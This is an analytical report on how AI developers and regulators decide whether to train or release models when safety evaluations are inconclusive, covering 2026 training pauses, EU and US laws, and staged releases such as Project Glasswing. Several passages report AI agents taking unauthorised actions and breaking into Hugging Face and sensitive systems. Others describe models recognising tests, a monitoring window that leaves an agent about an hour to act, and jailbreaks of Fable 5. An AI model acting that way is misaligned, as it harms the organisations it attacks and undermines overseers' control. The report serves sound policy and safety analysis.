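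Version 3 replaces the pledge with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on and with risk reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts must review. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding, but it credits the old policy with forcing it to develop the safeguards it switched on in 2025. It is uncertain whether public goals will exert the same pressure.

People also disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

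### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both companies paused some training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

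OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour, long enough to do considerable damage. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

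These conditions were reasonable, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough. Containment is easier to check, since a company can let its strongest existing models try to break out. Relying on evidence from smaller training runs again means extrapolating, which is least reliable for abilities that appear only in the larger model.

In mid-August, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the company could choose to pause without being required to.

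In September, OpenAI again paused training of its newest models after more reports that its agents had gained access to sensitive systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, between the second pause and the resumption, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, but admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

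Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and must stop if that rate reaches a set level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A run would stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time.

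Giving each reviewer a veto protects against one optimistic manager, but all the reviewers work for a company that wants the model. The review also comes late, at the reinforcement learning stage. This follows pretraining, which Pachocki describes as the stage that creates abilities that are hard to predict. Waiting until then gives the reviewers a model to test, and a newly pretrained model without tools can do little by itself. But the developer has already paid for the most unpredictable step, and the finished weights could be stolen.

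*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that staff are arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some employees think the problem can be solved, and some fear that executives will put profit first. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how widely staff share these views.

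OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic responded to the proposal to keep models in-house by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If the employees' fears are justified, OpenAI's answer is not enough, because a model that nobody can control is dangerous even before its release.

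### Whether holding back alone changes anything

Developers often reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports Anthropic's reasoning that if other companies release dangerous models, withholding its own would hardly make the world safer. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan added that a company that stopped training while others continued would lose its credibility to talk about risks. Such a company could still study its existing models but would learn nothing first-hand about newer ones.

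The argument that holding back achieves little if rivals proceed is strongest for misuse. If a rival's model will help a novice make a weapon, withholding an equally helpful one protects few people. The argument is much weaker for accidents during training, because each run adds its own danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If one stops, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 41% to 34%. Restraint at OpenAI would have prevented its agents from attacking Hugging Face, whatever its rivals did.

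A simple game shows why companies keep training and when they shouldn't. Suppose being ahead of a rival is worth 3 to a company and being behind is worth −3. Each training run by either company also lowers each company's payoff by 2, the expected loss from a disaster. The table gives the first company's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −5 |
| Company trains | +1 | −4 |

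Each company does better by training, whatever the other does, yet when both train they end up at −4 instead of the 0 they could have had. If a run instead does 4 units of harm to each company, a company is better off holding back even if its rival goes ahead. So beyond some level of danger, competition can't justify a run, and a company that counted the losses to everyone else would stop at a lower level.

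How much a pause achieves also depends on the company's lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a leader that stops can delay the next level of capability by up to three months. Anthropic says it will keep to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead, which is when a pause would cause the longest delay. But those commitments would not bind it in a close race, when companies are most tempted to rush.

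### Agreeing to slow down together

The game has a better outcome if both companies can make binding commitments. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Anthropic had just said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. In July, employees published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and Axios later counted more than 1,200 signatories at leading AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve capabilities more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026).

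The US government has applied the competition argument to countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. This is a serious objection to an agreement among American companies alone. It answers the employees less well, because they had asked for an international agreement, and only negotiation can test whether China would join one. The argument also doesn't justify skipping work on security, since a country loses its lead if a rival steals its best model.

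Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. Pachocki proposes a limit based on a model's loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross it until they could understand and monitor models better, for example because someone had found a replacement for reading the models' written reasoning. One advantage of this proposal is that it sets in advance both where developers would stop and what would allow them to continue.

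The loss is hard to compare between companies, however. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Companies could make their losses comparable by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using a shared text that none of them had trained on. They would still need a second limit for reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its loss.

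## What do AI laws require when the evaluation is incomplete?

The European Union and several American states have laws on advanced AI, which can hold every company to the same limit whether or not its rivals agree to it. But most of these laws have no rule for a developer that cannot carry out an evaluation or learns nothing from it. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice that lets a developer go ahead only after concluding that the risk is acceptable. The American state laws mainly require developers to publish how they decide.

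### How the EU decides that a risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as models with systemic risk. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It has no rule for what the provider must do if the evaluation is inconclusive.

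The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills much of this gap. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how a provider can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta had not signed.

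Under the code, a provider first identifies the risks its model could pose, which must always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then evaluates the model and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. For each of these four risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

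The code lets the provider choose the risk tiers, so it does not set how much risk is too much. But it does not allow a threshold as vague as "significantly help" unless the provider adds a measurable criterion. The provider will probably use a cutoff score on a proxy test, and the tier's reliability will then be limited by how well that test predicts the real danger.

The provider must also add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example if someone gives it better tools. The assessment may be wrong because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. The safeguards may also fail.

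Suppose a provider sets a tier at a 50% success rate on simulated attacks, and its model succeeds 30% of the time. Earlier tests underestimated the provider's models by up to 15 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add another 10. The cautious estimate is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%, so the provider should treat the tier as reached. Without the allowance for better tools, the estimate would be 45%, below the tier. The code doesn't specify how large this safety margin must be, and a provider that wants to release a model has a reason to keep it small.

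An inconclusive evaluation therefore doesn't prevent a release by itself. It should widen the safety margin, which may put the model in a higher tier with stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards for this reason under its own policy, before the code existed.

### When the risk is not acceptable

If the provider can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, it must not proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

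This rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. A provider should therefore stop a training run if it can't justify the risk of continuing, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The code also requires providers to run quick tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training computation, and to forecast when they will have a model in the next tier. These forecasts may miss an ability that appears suddenly.

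The provider bears the burden of proof but also judges whether it has met that burden. The code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Its only application of the principle is that providers should take trends in AI research and adoption into account when they identify risks. It doesn't require them to assume the worst about a danger they can't measure.

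### Missing outside evaluations

The code normally requires a provider to have independent experts evaluate the model, but it makes an exception if the provider looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A provider whose search fails may still release the model, but it must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the exception to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

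This is a sensible exception because few people are qualified to test for some of these dangers. But an evaluator may turn down the work because the provider offers too little time or access, and the provider could then benefit from the exception. The code limits this by requiring adequate access and resources. It lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

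The exception does not cover evaluators who start work and reach no conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the code, a provider whose evaluator reached no conclusion would have to rely on the general safety margin. It would be reasonable to treat an abandoned evaluation at least as cautiously as one that never began, since the evaluator has found a reason to distrust the available tests.

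### Relying on a comparable model

A provider can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the reference model. The reference model must have gone through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must know it well, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

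- the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

If the provider is unsure about the benchmark scores or the differences between the models, it must allow a wide enough margin. A model that qualifies doesn't need an outside evaluation for that risk. If the older model later stops qualifying as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

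This saves work on small or specialised models. It resembles the argument that a new warhead design needs no explosive test if it is close enough to tested designs. But two AI models that score near the top of a benchmark may not be equally dangerous. A model on the market before July 2025 can also serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code.

Small differences may also add up, as they do when developers measure each model's marginal risk against the previous model's. A new model that completes the remaining steps of the assessment can apparently become a reference for the next model, and the code does not require a fixed reference.

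### What the AI Office learns, and when

Before releasing a model, the provider must write a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and what would make this reasoning fail. The report must describe the uncertainties and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results.

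The provider must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. One of the code's examples is a development that casts doubt on whether test results carry over to real use. A provider would therefore have to reassess a model it had cleared if it later found that the model had recognised the tests. For its most capable models, a provider must normally send an update at least every six months.

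The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the provider's reasons for proceeding. But the provider doesn't have to wait for the office to read or approve anything before releasing the model, so a weak justification may go unnoticed until people have started using it.

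### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

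The Commission can act on the ground that information is missing. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a provider's answers are insufficient. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then require safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A provider that follows the code must show that the risk is acceptable, but officials who want to order safeguards on this ground must support their concern with evidence. If their evaluation is also inconclusive, they may be unable to order safeguards on this ground, although they could still fine a provider that had skipped a required evaluation.

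The AI Office used its powers within a month by sending its first formal requests for information. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In others, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

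Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about their agents' break-ins insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

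Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and this may be an obstacle because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. However, the code's preamble says, based on the Act's recitals, that providers should manage systemic risk throughout development. The dispute matters for training decisions because, if the exemption applies, signatories have promised to do more during development than the Act requires.

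The Commission also needs people who can check what providers tell it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 staff. A statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* had supported a safety unit of 100. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If this succeeds, officials will depend less on the companies' results, but they will face the same ethical limits and the same problem of models that can detect when they are being tested.

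Virkkunen's public position is stricter than the code. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code allows a company to release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. OpenAI gave that kind of reason for releasing GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical.

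### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which was vetoed, as a stricter version of the law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish its safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks of using their own models internally.

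SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it lets the developer choose the rule for that decision. The developer could promise to treat every unresolved danger as real, or only to consider the evidence. The law does not require any particular evaluation or bar a developer from releasing a model whose evaluation was inconclusive.

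The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so a disagreement about wording, like the one over whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, can become a legal dispute. The threat of fines makes voluntary policies more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

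SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may say that a test was inconclusive and release the model anyway, but it may not present the test as proof of safety. This rule helps buyers and journalists who read the report closely, but not people harmed by the released model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes an approach similar to California's. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. A court applying the ban might have had to decide whether it was reasonable to release a model without a decisive evaluation. The final law, like California's, leaves that question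 to the developer.

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also concern outside verification of AI. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped an evaluation or described an inconclusive one as a success. But an audit can't supply a result that no test can produce, so even after an audit, the developer would still have to decide whether to deploy or scale the system without that evidence.

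### Federal requests and promises

The US government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but it has not passed a law requiring this. After Anthropic postponed the general release of Mythos, Westword described an early plan for officials to review powerful models before approving their release. Semafor later reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing cybersecurity risks, and did not plan to publish it.

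Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. It may be enough for cybersecurity, since OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra in 25 days, but it would be too short for a study like the harmless-virus trial, which took eight weeks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company must wait if the assessors need more time, or whether the assessors may object at all.

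Semafor's columnist argues that the secrecy hides little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the main purpose is to give the government time to prepare for what is coming. The columnist may be right about the science, but a government can publish its rule for handling inconclusive results without revealing how it tests for cyberattacks. Officials can also influence a release informally. Westword reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos.

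On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that released a model without finishing its evaluation would not face a fine, but it would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government.

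### Where the rules are silent

| Regime | Trigger | Evidence required | If the evidence is lacking | Who decides on release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the code | A model with systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluations, normally including outside ones | The provider widens its safety margin, and may not proceed unless it finds the risk acceptable | The provider, though the Commission can intervene | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
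| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No rule except the developer's own | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer's frontier model, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No rule except the developer's own | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal framework | Release of a top American model | Access to the model 30 days before | Not public | Not public | None announced |
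| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls and an outside audit | No published rule | The company | None |

Britain has no law of this kind. UK AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no power to stop a release. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, so a missing assessment can block a release there. These assessments focus mainly on a service's output to the public and reveal less about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

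If a law has no rule for missing evidence, the developer may release the model. Under SB 53, a company with inconclusive test results is almost as free to do so as one with reassuring results, provided it describes them honestly. The lack of a rule in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the model. It also weakens the incentive to test, since a developer that runs no evaluation produces no bad results for regulators and courts to use. The company may still be sued after the model does harm, and a court could then ask whether releasing it was careless.

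A legislature could close the gap without solving the scientific problems by requiring developers to state in advance what they will do if an evaluation fails or is inconclusive, and then enforcing those commitments. California already enforces developers' promises, so it would only need to require this one. A national rule may become possible because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Voters' concerns about AI were part of the reason, according to surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. President Trump, who has promised never to "stifle" AI, could still veto such a law.

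## When can a limited release supply the missing evidence?

A developer that cannot get the evidence it needs before releasing a model may be able to get it through a staged release. The developer lets a few people use the model, monitors what happens, and widens or withdraws access by rules it set beforehand.

A limited release responds to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply when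 they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

### How much a trial can detect

Suppose a developer monitors one million requests, and a fault occurs independently in each at one of the rates below. In the last column, the monitor detects only one fault in five.

| Fault rate | Expected faults in the trial | Chance of at least one | Chance that the monitor notices one |
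|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2% |

The trial will almost certainly reveal the most common of these faults and will probably miss the rarest. A public service that handles a billion requests a day would produce the rarest fault about 100 times a day.

The same arithmetic helps a developer decide how fast to widen access. By the rule of three, a developer whose trial had no failures should be prepared for about 3*k* failures in a next stage with *k* times as many requests. That is about 6 failures for twice as many requests and 30 for ten times as many.

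A trial with trusted users reveals much less about misuse, because trusted users are not attackers. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for an attack. A service with ten million users would have about 100 attackers, but a trial with 5,000 random people would have only a 5% chance of including one, and vetting would reduce that further. If nobody attacks, the trial will end without an incident whether or not the safeguards work, so the result is no evidence about them.

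### Where learning by release works

A developer can safely learn from a release if it can detect the harm and reverse the release, and if the harm appears quickly and does limited damage in early cases. Four kinds of risk meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Risk | Can the developer detect it? | How soon does it appear? | How large is early harm? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
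| Chatbot errors | Often, from complaints and checks of sampled answers | Usually within days or weeks | Usually small | Yes, by correcting or withdrawing the model |
| Cyber misuse | Sometimes, from patterns in the requests | Days to months | From one stolen password to a hospital shutdown | It can end access but not recover stolen data |
| Biological misuse | Rarely, because the work happens in a laboratory | Months or years | Possibly an epidemic | It can end access but not an epidemic |
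| Misuse of published weights | Hardly ever, because people run the model on their own computers | Unpredictable | No limit on the number of users | No |

A limited release works best for finding chatbot errors, but developers can't rely on complaints alone. A patient who gets a confident wrong answer about a drug may never find out it was wrong, so someone has to check a random sample of answers.

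Cyber misuse is a harder case. Westword reports that a group Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese government used the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, but the group had already got into a few of them. The monitoring worked, and the company learnt something about how attackers use its models, though those organisations were harmed in the process.

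A year without a biological attack is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Few people try to make a biological weapon, and those who do may need years, so a year without an attack is likely even if the model would greatly help them. A limited release can still show how often safeguards block legitimate biologists and whether suspicious requests are arriving, but it cannot measure how much the model would help an attacker unless someone runs a proper trial alongside it.

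A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so it has to test the model first. It can find ordinary errors by offering the same model as an online service. That trial will not show what the model can do after strangers have removed its safeguards and retrained it, so testers have to try both themselves before publication.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 7 April announcement, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and planned to introduce new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, so that it could improve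 them before relying on them for a model like Mythos.

The trial produced good evidence about the model's value to defenders. In its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity, so anyone relying on the model's own ratings would have overestimated the danger.

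Anthropic also found that repairs could not keep up with the flaws it was reporting. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that it might have missed some patches. But it accepted that the backlog was a real problem. A test of the model's hacking ability would not have revealed this problem, because it depended on how much work volunteers could take on.

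The backlog has grown since. According to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, so this percentage may rise.

The security company VulnCheck reads the record less favourably. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claims of danger. But the trial kept the model away from attackers, so what happened to flaws that defenders found and reported is weak evidence of what an attacker could do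 with the same model.

A stronger criticism concerns the quality of the reports. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. Yet Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not security flaws, while confirming six as minor. One project is a small sample. The discrepancy may be partly because Anthropic now sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check, including 3,225 of the 5,087 reported by November. If so, the 94.2% figure comes from a review that most reports no longer go through.

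Outsiders can't fully check any of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers. It partly addresses the objection by publishing a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the text. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This prevents the company from rewriting its findings afterwards, but readers still can't judge how serious the undisclosed ones are.

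### From trusted partners to the public

The trial supplied much less evidence about misuse. According to a third party's summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic monitored its partners' use but did not block their requests. The trial therefore could not show whether blocking would stop an attacker, and a public release would depend on blocking that works. Vetting may also have failed to keep others out. VKTR, a trade news site, ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch.

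On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described its safeguards as robust enough.

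Both statements may have been true when Anthropic made them, since it had been testing the safeguards for weeks. But it had never said what result would count as robust enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had passed a test or the company had changed its mind about what it needed.

The evidence for the safeguards came from people paid or invited to attack them. Participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. When a request looks dangerous, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests too. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers gave up some privacy so that the company could learn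 from the release.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the safeguards, and argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

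According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, though it says government researchers who tested the safeguards also found them extraordinarily strong.

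The withdrawal showed that a company can recall a hosted model within hours, but there was no agreed rule for when it should. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks only after the withdrawal. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain it. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale before the launch, they could have argued about the score for one jailbreak, and users would have known what might end their access.

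Anthropic has since found ways to share the benefits without sharing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and the customer sees only the results. An attacker who got into the service could still learn about flaws in the code, but could not direct the model freely. In October, Anthropic moved to three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

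Even so, Anthropic missed a chance to collect better evidence when it added about 150 organisations to the programme. It could have admitted them in random order over several months and compared how quickly those with and without the model fixed their flaws. It may have had good reason to give the most critical organisations access first, but it could still have randomised the order among those of similar importance.

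### Medicines approved before the decisive trial

Drug regulators have much longer experience with provisional release. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can win this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit such as longer life. It must then run a confirmatory trial to establish whether patients get that benefit. Under the Animal Rule, by contrast, a human trial may never become possible.

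Companies have often been slow to deliver the promised trials. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the programme in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Of 278 applications approved in this way by the end of 2021, 104 still had incomplete trials. Some of those approvals were recent, but 35 of the 104 had missed their original completion date.

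Even after the FDA converts a drug's accelerated approval to regular approval, the drug may not help patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approvals of cancer drugs that were more than five years old. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. At least nine were therefore converted without such proof, for instance because the drugs delayed tumour growth, which may matter to patients but is another surrogate.

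Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a failed drug can stay on sale. The FDA approved it in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and American law let the drug stay on the market until the agency won the dispute in April 2023.

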